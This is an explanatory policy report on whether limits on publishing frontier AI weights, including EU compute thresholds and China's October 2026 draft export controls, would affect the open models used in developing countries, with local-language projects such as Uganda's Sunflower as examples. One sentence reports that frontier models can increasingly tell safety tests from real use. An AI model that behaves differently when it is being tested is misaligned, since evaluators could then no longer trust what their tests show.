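# Would limits on releasing frontier AI weights affect the models developing countries use?

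## What a frontier release threshold is and what is in dispute

A frontier release threshold is a line above which an AI developer may not publish a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), or may publish them only with permission. Governments and researchers who propose such thresholds want to restrict the few most capable models of the day, known as the frontier tier, and leave all others free to download. Many AI projects in developing countries build on open models far below that tier, and people disagree about whether a threshold would still change what those projects can use.

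The idea has moved from papers toward policy, most visibly in China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' use of their strongest models. One option was to ban public release altogether. Beijing had not decided that summer. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets Xi Jinping's July speech on AI as supporting both openness and control, with the balance between them still undecided. Draft export controls followed in October.

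### From a downloaded model to a local one

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns input text into output text. Nearly all parameters are weights, and policy writing uses the two words interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of these models usually keep the training data and training code private, so "open source" is usually the wrong name.

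Suppose a university team in Kano, in northern Nigeria, wants an assistant that answers health workers' questions in Hausa. The team can't train one from scratch. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and even a modest model needs trillions of words of text, far more than exists online in Hausa. The team therefore downloads a base model, which is a general model that another developer has already trained on text of every kind. It picks one with 8 billion parameters, which runs on a single good graphics card.

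That base model was trained on little Hausa text. The team first does continued pretraining, which means training the model further to predict the next piece of text, now on Hausa newspapers, web pages and radio transcripts. Afterwards the model writes better Hausa but does not yet behave like an assistant. The team teaches it to do so through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example questions with good answers.

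Good examples are expensive if nurses have to write them all, so the team can use distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) writes answers and a smaller one (the student) trains on them. Bengio and colleagues cite work that produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples generated by a state-of-the-art teacher. The teacher's weights don't have to be open, because the team needs only its outputs.

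The result is a local model, adapted to the language and tasks of one place. Several national projects in Europe have taken the same approach. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, the commentator consensusdrift counts six that built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, and observes that such projects must find a new base if their supplier stops publishing models. The Kano team faces the same risk, and a second one if it relies on a teacher model.

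### Measuring a model by its training

Many proposed thresholds use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, traces the approximation to research at OpenAI in 2020. With round numbers for the Kano team's 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives the following.

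| Step | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of the base model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Continued pretraining in Hausa | 2 billion | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Fine-tuning | 25 million | 1.2 × 10^18 |

The original developer did nearly all of the computing. Continued pretraining adds about one part in 7,500 to that amount, so local adaptation on this scale will not push a small model over a compute threshold that its base model stayed under.

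A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each token, and N then counts only these active parameters. This matters a good deal for large open models. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25, about thirty times as much and above a 10^25 threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting frontier models for national use, estimates compute for the EU AI Act from the hardware (number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of that speed actually used) and gives the formula, with active parameters, as a cross-check. The estimate for its larger model is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well under 10^25.

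### Three ways to draw the line

A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute. The best known is the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. This presumption gives the developer extra duties but does not forbid publication. European guidance also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model with about a billion parameters and a substantial training dataset would typically reach the lower figure. By the formula, that takes about 17 trillion tokens. The Kano team's base model used seven times as much compute as the lower figure and one-fourteenth as much as the higher one.

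The thresholds in proposed international agreements vary even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that would prohibit training above a limit, whether or not anyone publishes the resulting model, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upward, which would cover the Kano team's base model and most other useful ones.

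Supporters of compute thresholds like them because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds for this reason, but calls compute an indirect proxy for risk and concedes that better training methods "would soon render any fixed threshold outdated".

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of its size. The fullest recent version is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. It sorts models into a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (staged or restricted release) and a red zone (no release until re-evaluation). Evaluators are to judge a model by the most dangerous behaviour a well-resourced group could get from it after fine-tuning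 away its safeguards, so an open model reaches a given zone at a lower level of tested capability than a closed one. The yellow zone can delay a full release without preventing it. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations.

Testing has weaknesses that counting operations does not. It happens only after the developer has paid to train the model, and Tse and colleagues note that frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Because size plays no part, a small model would also cross the threshold if it became good enough at, say, finding software vulnerabilities.

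A relative threshold depends on how a model compares with other current models, such as whether it ranks in the global top ten. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) considers a rule that would apply, for three months at a time, to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning had reporting duties in mind, but a release limit could work the same way. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would rise with the next record. This automatically exempts ordinary models. It also allows the release of a model capable of real harm once enough others have overtaken it, which is hard to defend if the rule was meant to prevent harm.

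### Why a new rule acts on future releases

Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, can delete their own copies, but copies on private machines remain. Bengio and colleagues think deletion still stops many casual misusers. Nobody can recall modified versions of a model either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how users fine-tune, compress and merge a released model and upload the results, with no link back to the developer and no assurance that the original safety evaluation still applies.

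Both sides accept that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, that defends open models, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, cites this as a reason why open models may carry more risk.

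So if a release threshold were adopted tomorrow, the Kano team would keep its downloaded file and everything built on it. Any loss would come later, when the base model is outdated and the team looks for a replacement. A different kind of rule restricts the use of weights that are already public. The July 2026 letter responded to reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models at American companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on national dependence on foreign AI, therefore advises governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying open.

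### The two claims

Advocates of tiered release argue that a limit on the top tier would leave ordinary models alone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that "for most systems, open access may remain appropriate". They would use restricted channels, such as downloads for credentialed researchers only, for frontier models that exceed defined safety thresholds, and would not require existing models to be withdrawn. They oppose a single rule for all open models partly because the models differ so much. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Tse and colleagues also confine their framework to models at or near the frontier, to avoid "imposing frictions on the broader open ecosystem".

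Amodei's position is similar, though it concerns testing rather than release itself. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals that would exempt weaker ones entirely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a ban would shield companies like his own from competition. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests, and several of them sell chips or publish open models.

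Critics focus on countries that cannot train their own models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, only 30 of which offer the graphics processors (GPUs) AI needs. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States holds about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. For other countries, downloading weights is one of the few ways to use AI without going through a foreign provider. Gomes argues that restricting these downloads would deepen dependence and lead users to turn to informal channels and suppliers with less oversight.

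This objection to a frontier threshold is weaker than it first appears. Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives" and accepts that limits can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme. Gomes also writes that countries without large computing facilities download smaller versions that fit on conventional servers, and that these may fall below the thresholds that trigger the EU's heavier obligations. Gomes regards that as a gap in regulation, but for users in Kano it seems to exempt the models they can run.

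Hardware requirements support the same conclusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the large open model Kimi K3, recommends running it on 64 or more accelerator chips, which few universities anywhere could spare. Universities could still rent access from a hosting company, so open frontier weights are of some use even to people who never download them.

The advocates' claim also has a weakness, because it is about which models a rule names and largely leaves out where small models come from. A developer barred from publishing its largest model might also stop publishing smaller models in the same family, or might forbid others to train on its outputs. Özcan and colleagues themselves expect that capability gains may eventually leave "most of the world without access" to some models, and consider this a natural consequence of sound risk policy.

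The answer depends on four things. The first is which models people in developing countries use now. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes the choice for African developers as a practical one of affordability, access and agency, which suggests but does not prove that they use small models. The second is where the threshold is set. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover the Kano team's base model, while one of 10^26 would be more than a hundred times too high to cover it. The third is whether new small models keep coming, and keep improving, when the largest stay closed. The fourth is whether small models stay exempt. A model that is exempt today may not be in three years if legislators lower the threshold or if small models learn to do what only frontier models can do now.

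## Which AI models are used in developing countries

Most AI users in developing countries use a chatbot app, and the best-known apps run on closed models. Small open models matter mainly to teams that build tools for local languages, like the one in Kano. Many businesses pay a hosting company to run a large open model for them. A limit on publishing weights would affect each group differently, so the common premise that most AI projects in poorer countries run on small open models has to be checked for each one.

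### Chatbot apps

ChatGPT is the most-used AI platform. More than 40 percent of its traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Their large populations explain much of this share. The World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows that high-income countries had three times as many visits per internet user as upper-middle-income countries in May 2025, eight times as many as lower-middle-income ones, and nearly 50 times as many as low-income ones. Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening* reports that adoption has grown more than four times faster in low- and middle-income countries than in wealthier ones. Their low starting point helps to explain the faster growth.

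Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates that cover several chatbots. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 14.1 percent of working-age people in the Global South used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with 24.7 percent in the Global North. iAfrica reports Microsoft's estimates for early 2026 as 10.1 percent for Nigeria, 8.7 percent for Kenya and less than 8 percent for Uganda.

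Microsoft estimates these numbers from data its software sends back, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimates cover only selected AI websites and apps, and that some countries receive a regional average. A farmer who texts questions to a service running a local model would probably not be counted.

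DeepSeek does not fit neatly into the open or closed category, because the Chinese company publishes its model weights but also runs a chatbot. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It puts DeepSeek's market share at 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, where American services face restrictions. People use the chatbot partly because it is free and requires no credit card, and partly because of how it is distributed. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that in many places DeepSeek was both popular and the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

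People who use free chatbots don't download weights. If China stopped DeepSeek from releasing the weights of its next model, the company could still offer its free chatbot on its own servers. A limit on releasing weights would therefore barely affect the most common kind of AI use in developing countries.

### Large open models on rented machines

A hosting company loads an open model onto its own chips and charges customers for each token the model reads or writes. Customers need an internet connection and a way to pay, but not their own graphics cards. Because anyone may host an open model, several companies can sell access to the same one and compete on price.

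Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed ones. 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*, puts the price of a million output tokens at about $3.40 for Moonshot's Kimi, $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5. A service that generates 100 million output tokens a month would pay about $340 for Kimi, $2,500 for Claude or $3,000 for GPT-5.5.

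allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report from Radio France Internationale, describes the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as gaining ground among African companies. One user is Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and detects fraud. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) says that Curacel added GLM models to the Western ones it already used, and found that GLM gave comparable results at a lower price for high-volume work such as extracting data, classifying documents and answering customers. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in promoting Chinese models, but the price gap makes its account plausible.

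Switching between models takes little effort. IDinsight, which advises development organisations, recommends that they access models through OpenRouter, a gateway that lets an app change providers without new code. An organisation that follows this advice may switch between closed and open models from one month to the next.

It is hard to say how common open models are in developing countries. Mozilla, which surveyed more than 950 developers for its first report on open-source AI, estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use and 4 percent of the revenue. Those figures are worldwide and include small models as well as large ones.

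These businesses are the most exposed to a frontier threshold because the models they rent are among the largest open-weight models. If Moonshot had to keep its next Kimi closed, Curacel could still buy access from Moonshot if China allowed the sale, but it could not buy from a rival host or run the model on its own machines. Prices would probably be higher without competing hosts, though closed models also compete with one another, and the cheapest might still suit high-volume work.

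### Small models and what downloads reveal

Download counts are the usual evidence that small open models dominate. According to an August 2026 Hugging Face report, summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and models above 100 billion for 1 percent. Models between those sizes, including the 8-billion-parameter model that the Kano team would download, account for the remaining 16 percent or so.

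The 83 percent figure provides little information about chatbots or assistants. One of the most downloaded models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that search software can find sentences with similar meanings, and it cannot answer questions. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026.

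Download totals for whole model families look more relevant. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's open models, mainly the Qwen family, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. But these totals include models of every size and don't show where the users live.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Automated software may download the same file thousands of times, while a company may download it once and serve a million people. For example, the page for Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, one of the newer versions in the Sunflower family of Ugandan language models, showed 395 downloads in a month. That count doesn't include people who use a Sunflower model through an app or a paid connection.

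Counts of derivatives, which are new models made from an existing one, come closer to measuring adaptation. The Hugging Face report found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. These counts include many repackaged models. The AI Wire reports that 28,531 are Qwen models converted to a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Fortune reports that Alibaba's own count of derivatives is about twice as high as Hugging Face's.

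Reporting from Africa supports the idea that small models are popular with developers there, but does not measure their popularity. A *New York Times* article of August 2026, quoted by Human Progress, describes "thousands of developers across Africa" who turned to Chinese models within a year. According to a Chinese state radio summary of the same article, 总台环球资讯广播's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026), most of those interviewed wanted a model that ran reliably on limited hardware rather than the most advanced one.

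Much of the AI that governments use is not a language model. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that governments in lower-income countries use AI mostly for decision support, analysis of maps and satellite images, and early warnings. They rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which produces a forecast or a classification instead of text. One example is the weather warning system that China's weather agency upgraded for Djibouti in July 2026. Release limits that covered only the most capable general-purpose models would not affect most of these systems.

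### Local models

The premise is best supported for models built for local languages. The table lists well-known examples. Singapore and Canada are not developing countries, but the models listed from them support languages spoken in many developing countries.

| Model | Country | Base model | Parameters | Languages | Availability and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | Uganda | Qwen 3 | 14 and 32 billion | 31 Ugandan languages | Weather and crop advice for farmers; download and paid connection |
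| Sunflower previews | Uganda | Qwen 3.5; Gemma 4 | 9 billion; about 2 billion | 67; 69 African languages | Trial versions for download |
| SEA-LION v4 | Singapore | Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 11 Southeast Asian languages | Download |
| Sailor | Singapore | Qwen | 0.5 to 20 billion | Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay, Lao | Download |
| Sahabat-AI | Indonesia | Gemma 2 | 9 billion | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese | Download; chat service from Indosat and GoTo |
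| Typhoon 2.1 | Thailand | Gemma 3 | 4 and 12 billion | Thai, English | Download |
| Latam-GPT | Chile, with regional partners | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Spanish, Portuguese | Public launch in 2026 |
| Sarvam-M | India | Mistral Small | 24 billion | 10 Indian languages, English | Download and paid connection |
| InkubaLM | South Africa | None | 0.4 billion | Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu, isiXhosa | Download |
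| Tiny Aya | Canada | None | 3.35 billion | About 70 | Download, for laptops and phones |

Nearly all of these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and even Latam-GPT is far smaller than the trillion-parameter models that Chinese companies now publish. Every team started from a model by Alibaba, Google, Meta or Mistral, except those that built InkubaLM and Tiny Aya, which are both very small.

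A model can be available for download without anyone relying on it. Sunflower has better evidence of real use than most. Xinhua and allAfrica both describe farmers using it to get weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 languages, and a Chinese radio summary mentions a Ugandan coffee grower who uses it to discuss his crops and farm management. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, describes an official launch in October 2025, with farmers, students and nurses as intended users. None of these sources shows how many people use it regularly.

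### Why teams choose small models

Memory is the first limit on which models people can run. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model needs about two gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, plus some working space. Sunbird AI's technical page *Sunflower-32B* lists 33 billion parameters in this format, which take up 66 gigabytes. That is too much for any gaming card but fits on one large data-centre chip. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Sunbird AI offers its 9-billion-parameter model as a compressed download of about 7.9 gigabytes, which runs on the graphics card that Google provides free in its Colab notebooks. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter would still need 500 gigabytes.

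Training a small model further is cheap. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) report in *Sunflower* that continued pretraining of their model's 32-billion-parameter version took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. That is about 64 chip-hours, or $320 at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour. The 14-billion-parameter version took 24 chip-hours. Failed attempts and later training stages add to the cost, but a university department could still afford it.

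The text was much harder to get, because little writing in most Ugandan languages exists online. The team scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, digitised dictionaries, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. It also used machine translation to produce more text for several languages that had little. All this came to only about 750 million characters after cleaning. Shikoh Gitau, who heads the African consultancy Qhala, estimates in the *Foreign Policy* article that training a model in African languages may cost 3 to 30 times as much as in English.

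Developers often cite running costs as well. Several people in the *New York Times* article compared using a downloaded model to owning a house and using a closed model to renting one. Xinhua gives the example of JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. Its founder, Sentai Simons, used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese model for roughly $25,000, including maintenance, and estimates that a service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million.

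A downloaded model looks less attractive when compared with a large open model on a rented machine than with an expensive closed one. Keeping one data-centre chip running all month to serve a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,600 at the same assumed $5 an hour. An organisation could spend that money on about a billion output tokens from Kimi at the price quoted above, enough for about 2 million answers of 500 tokens each. Below that volume, Kimi is cheaper, despite being a much larger model. Using a smaller model on a cheaper card would improve the case for the downloaded model, as would counting the tokens that Kimi reads. Renting the 64 chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $230,000 a month on the same assumption.

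Cost explains why few teams run large models themselves, but only partly explains why they run small ones. Another reason is that a clinic or farm adviser may have no reliable internet connection. Tech To The Rescue's *How social impact organizations use open source AI to protect data* describes field teams that can run open models offline on a laptop, while a head office runs the same model in the cloud. Munga lists similar reasons for Sunbird AI's use of Google's Gemma in newer work. Gemma's smaller models need less computing power, fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which helps people who can't read well.

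Basic phones can't run an offline model, and the World Bank finds that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. AI services for basic phones have to run on a server and reach people by text message or voice call. The Center for Global Development describes nonprofit services of this kind, including one from Jacaranda Health that answers mothers' questions, and concludes from early data that AI applications can work at scale even where people lack internet connections. Poor connectivity therefore favours a small model when staff carry their own device, but much less when a central service handles the messages.

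The other common reason is control over data. Laws may restrict where patient notes and court files can be stored, and a local model lets an organisation keep them on its own machine. Tech To The Rescue adds that a closed provider's customers rely on the provider's assurances about compliance. An organisation could get the same control by running a large open model, if it could afford the chips.

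Language also affects which models developers use, but it is more a reason to train a model further than to choose a small one. Xinhua reports that Sunflower's developer, Ernest Mwebaze, tested Chinese and American models and chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better. Scores published by Akera and colleagues show that neither Qwen 3 nor Gemma 3 could translate these languages usefully before further training, and which of the two did better depended on the measure. A team with enough money could give a large open model the same extra training.

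### How local models compare with frontier models

Sunflower has the most detailed comparison. Akera and colleagues wanted a test that resembled daily life in Uganda, so they had a language model write a five-sentence English text for each of 20 categories, such as medical conversations, banking, farming advice and local council meetings. Professional translators translated the 100 sentences into 31 Ugandan languages, which gave 6,200 translations to test, counting both directions. Every language model tested received the same instructions.

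The main measure, chrF, compares short runs of characters in the machine's translation with those in the human one. A score of 1 means the two are identical. The measure suits Ugandan languages because many of their words combine a stem with several prefixes and endings, and chrF gives partial credit for a word that is nearly right.

The team also used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on science, history, mathematics and other subjects. It is part of AfroBench, a larger collection of tests in African languages. Three of the languages in AfriMMLU are spoken in Uganda: Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

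| Model | Into English (chrF) | From English (chrF) | AfriMMLU, three languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.435 | 0.357 | 41.7 |
| Sunflower 14B | 0.419 | 0.366 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.308 | 0.237 | – |

On one measure of translation quality, the small Ugandan models beat every large model in the test. Their lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was modest for translation into English and wider for translation out of English. On BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, Gemini was slightly ahead of Sunflower 32B for translation out of English. The paper's main result, a lead in 24 of the 31 languages, is attributed to the 14-billion-parameter model in the text but to the larger one in a figure caption. Adaptation still made a big difference. The unadapted Qwen 3 32B averaged 0.192 across both directions,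 and Sunflower 32B averaged 0.400.

When asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport in Uganda, Sunflower 14B listed the steps, but ChatGPT misinterpreted the question as one about the distance to a town. Sunflower's developers picked this example themselves, but this kind of failure would make a chatbot useless to an Acholi speaker, whatever its other abilities.

On the knowledge test, however, GPT-4o beat Sunflower 32B, scoring 64.8 percent to 41.7. The unadapted Qwen 3 32B scored 28.2 percent and InkubaLM 24.0. If each question has four options, as in the English test that AfriMMLU adapts, guessing would earn about 25 percent. GPT-4o would then be about 40 points above chance, Sunflower 32B about 17, and InkubaLM no better than chance. GPT-4o's lead over Sunflower 32B was largest in Swahili, at 77.4 percent to 49.4.

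These results don't prove that small models are good at language and poor at knowledge in general. The translation scores average 31 languages, many with very little written text, while the knowledge test covers three of the better documented ones. GPT-4o might do much worse on science questions in Acholi, which AfriMMLU doesn't cover. Akera and colleagues also took GPT-4o's score from another study, so the testing conditions may have differed. They had optimised Sunflower for translation, not multiple-choice questions. But these details alone can't explain a gap of 23 points.

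Volunteers who used Sunflower found other problems. It invented facts, even after a training stage meant to reduce this, and it tried to answer questions about things that don't exist. When someone wrote in Dhopadhola, for which it had little training text, it sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o now have stronger successors, which may have closed the gap in translation. Models have improved quickly in Korean. In Microsoft's report, GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Korean has far more text online than Acholi, so models may improve more slowly in Ugandan languages.

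Sunbird AI's newer previews cover many more languages, but their quality varies widely. The 9-billion-parameter preview has an average chrF translation score of 0.56 in Hausa, the language of the Kano team, but only 0.17 in Kanuri, which is spoken in north-east Nigeria. Sunbird AI advises having a speaker check the output in the weakest languages. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, a much smaller preview that also processes speech, scores 0.50 on Hausa text and gets roughly one word in four wrong when transcribing Hausa.

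### Good enough, or all that people can afford?

Some African developers prefer small models on their merits. Gitau argues for "minimum viable intelligence", small models that specialise in one field such as agriculture, medicine or education and need less data. Kapur and Rosenberg make a related point about AI projects across the Global South in *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a study for the think tank New America based on interviews, surveys and case studies. They conclude that adoption depends more on how well a tool fits existing work and institutions than on its benchmark scores. They also find that scarce resources have led teams to inventive, frugal engineering.

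A larger foreign model may also lack the local knowledge a service needs, because adding parameters would not supply records that nobody collected. ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa* describes Cliniva, a health company that built its service on open resources from OpenAI and on MedGemma, Google's open medical models. Yulia Sidorova of Cliniva worries that models trained on global patient data miss what is different about a pregnancy in rural Kenya.

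But buyers with more choice often pick frontier models for at least some of their work. Rwanda has signed an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into its government and schools, according to the *Foreign Policy* summary. Curacel kept its Western models when it added cheaper Chinese ones. Even a model that suits its users well may not know enough to answer a nurse's question about an unusual drug interaction.

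Very little research measures whether using a more advanced model makes a difference to patients or farmers. The World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Center for Global Development lists as an open question whether more advanced models would make existing services more effective.

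On present evidence, a small adapted model is a reasonable first choice for translation in languages that large developers neglect, and probably for routine tasks such as sorting messages or extracting data. For open-ended medical or legal questions, people seem to use small models mainly because they can't afford better ones. The Kano team could use its own model to handle Hausa and a hosted frontier model to answer the harder questions in English. This would require an internet connection, permission to send patients' questions abroad, and a budget for tokens.

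## Which models the existing and proposed thresholds cover

Most local-language projects use base models that are far below the Chinese and American thresholds, and below the EU's by a smaller margin. The models above those thresholds are very large, and include open models like those that Curacel, the Nigerian insurance-technology company, rents from hosting services. China's draft export rules matter most because none of the American or European rules requires a developer to get government permission before publishing weights. The Chinese draft also includes tests that even a small model could meet.

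### The three tests in China's draft

China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies classes each one as prohibited or restricted, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, but they may export restricted ones with official approval. Other Chinese laws govern the approval process.

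In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI: large models, agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biotechnology and solar power.

The draft restricts any large model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten by evaluation results, call volume (the number of requests the model receives) or a comparable measure. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, presents these limits as a way to spare companies from guessing what regulators want. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, includes the 2 trillion parameter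 limit in its summary line, while DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasises the ranking.

Models would often meet some of the three tests but not others. A mixture-of-experts model can have trillions of parameters and still use fairly little training compute. A well-designed model could reach the top ten without being unusually large or expensive to train. Because meeting one test is enough, the draft covers more models than a plain 10^26 threshold would.

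Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft appeared, describes the options officials had discussed, which ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft's rules for open models are much closer to the lighter end.

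### What happens to an open release

Chinese officials treat publishing restricted weights as an export, but promise to approve it almost automatically. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so companies could usually export as soon as they had reported the export. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic publication.

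The spokesperson said that for other uses, the question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this test applies to the ways someone abroad might use a restricted model.

| How a user abroad gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Downloads weights from a new open release | Developer needs a licence, which should be close to automatic |
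| Uses the developer's app, website, online software or paid connection (API) | No control |
| Runs a lightweight version on a local device | No control |
| Uses a copy in the developer's own cloud outside China | Developer needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Runs a private copy of an unpublished model on its own servers | Developer needs a licence |

The last row could matter to a hospital or bank in a developing country. Suppose a Kenyan bank wants to use a restricted Chinese model whose weights are not public, but Kenyan rules or its own policy require it to keep customer data on its own machines. It can't use the API, because that would send the data off those machines. The developer would need a licence to supply a private copy, and the spokesperson did not promise that such licences would be automatic. If the developer had already published the weights, the bank could download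 them.

The exemption for local devices helps people who need to run a model on a phone or laptop, such as health workers without a reliable internet connection. It seems to let a company offer a smaller version of a restricted model for these devices without needing a licence. The wording doesn't make clear how much smaller the version must be to count as lightweight.

The spokesperson also promised more help for exports between members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, when the exports serve capacity building, technology sharing or common rules. China says it supports AI development in the Global South. Joining could make it easier for developing countries to get licences, but their access would then depend on diplomatic relations with Beijing.

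An automatic licence is weaker protection than an exemption, which would let developers release a model without waiting for an answer from officials. Under a licence, officials learn about each release in advance and could later withdraw the automatic treatment without rewriting the three tests. The present policy strongly favours openness, but the draft would create the procedure that a stricter government would need to restrict releases.

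### Registration and the first cases

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Under the ministry's announcement, it applies to transfers of ownership to a foreign party, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and cases in which the technology's owner comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

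The company then reports who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. These items suit a sale to a known buyer better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination and usually no price. Officials will have to decide what a developer should enter when anyone in the world may download the file.

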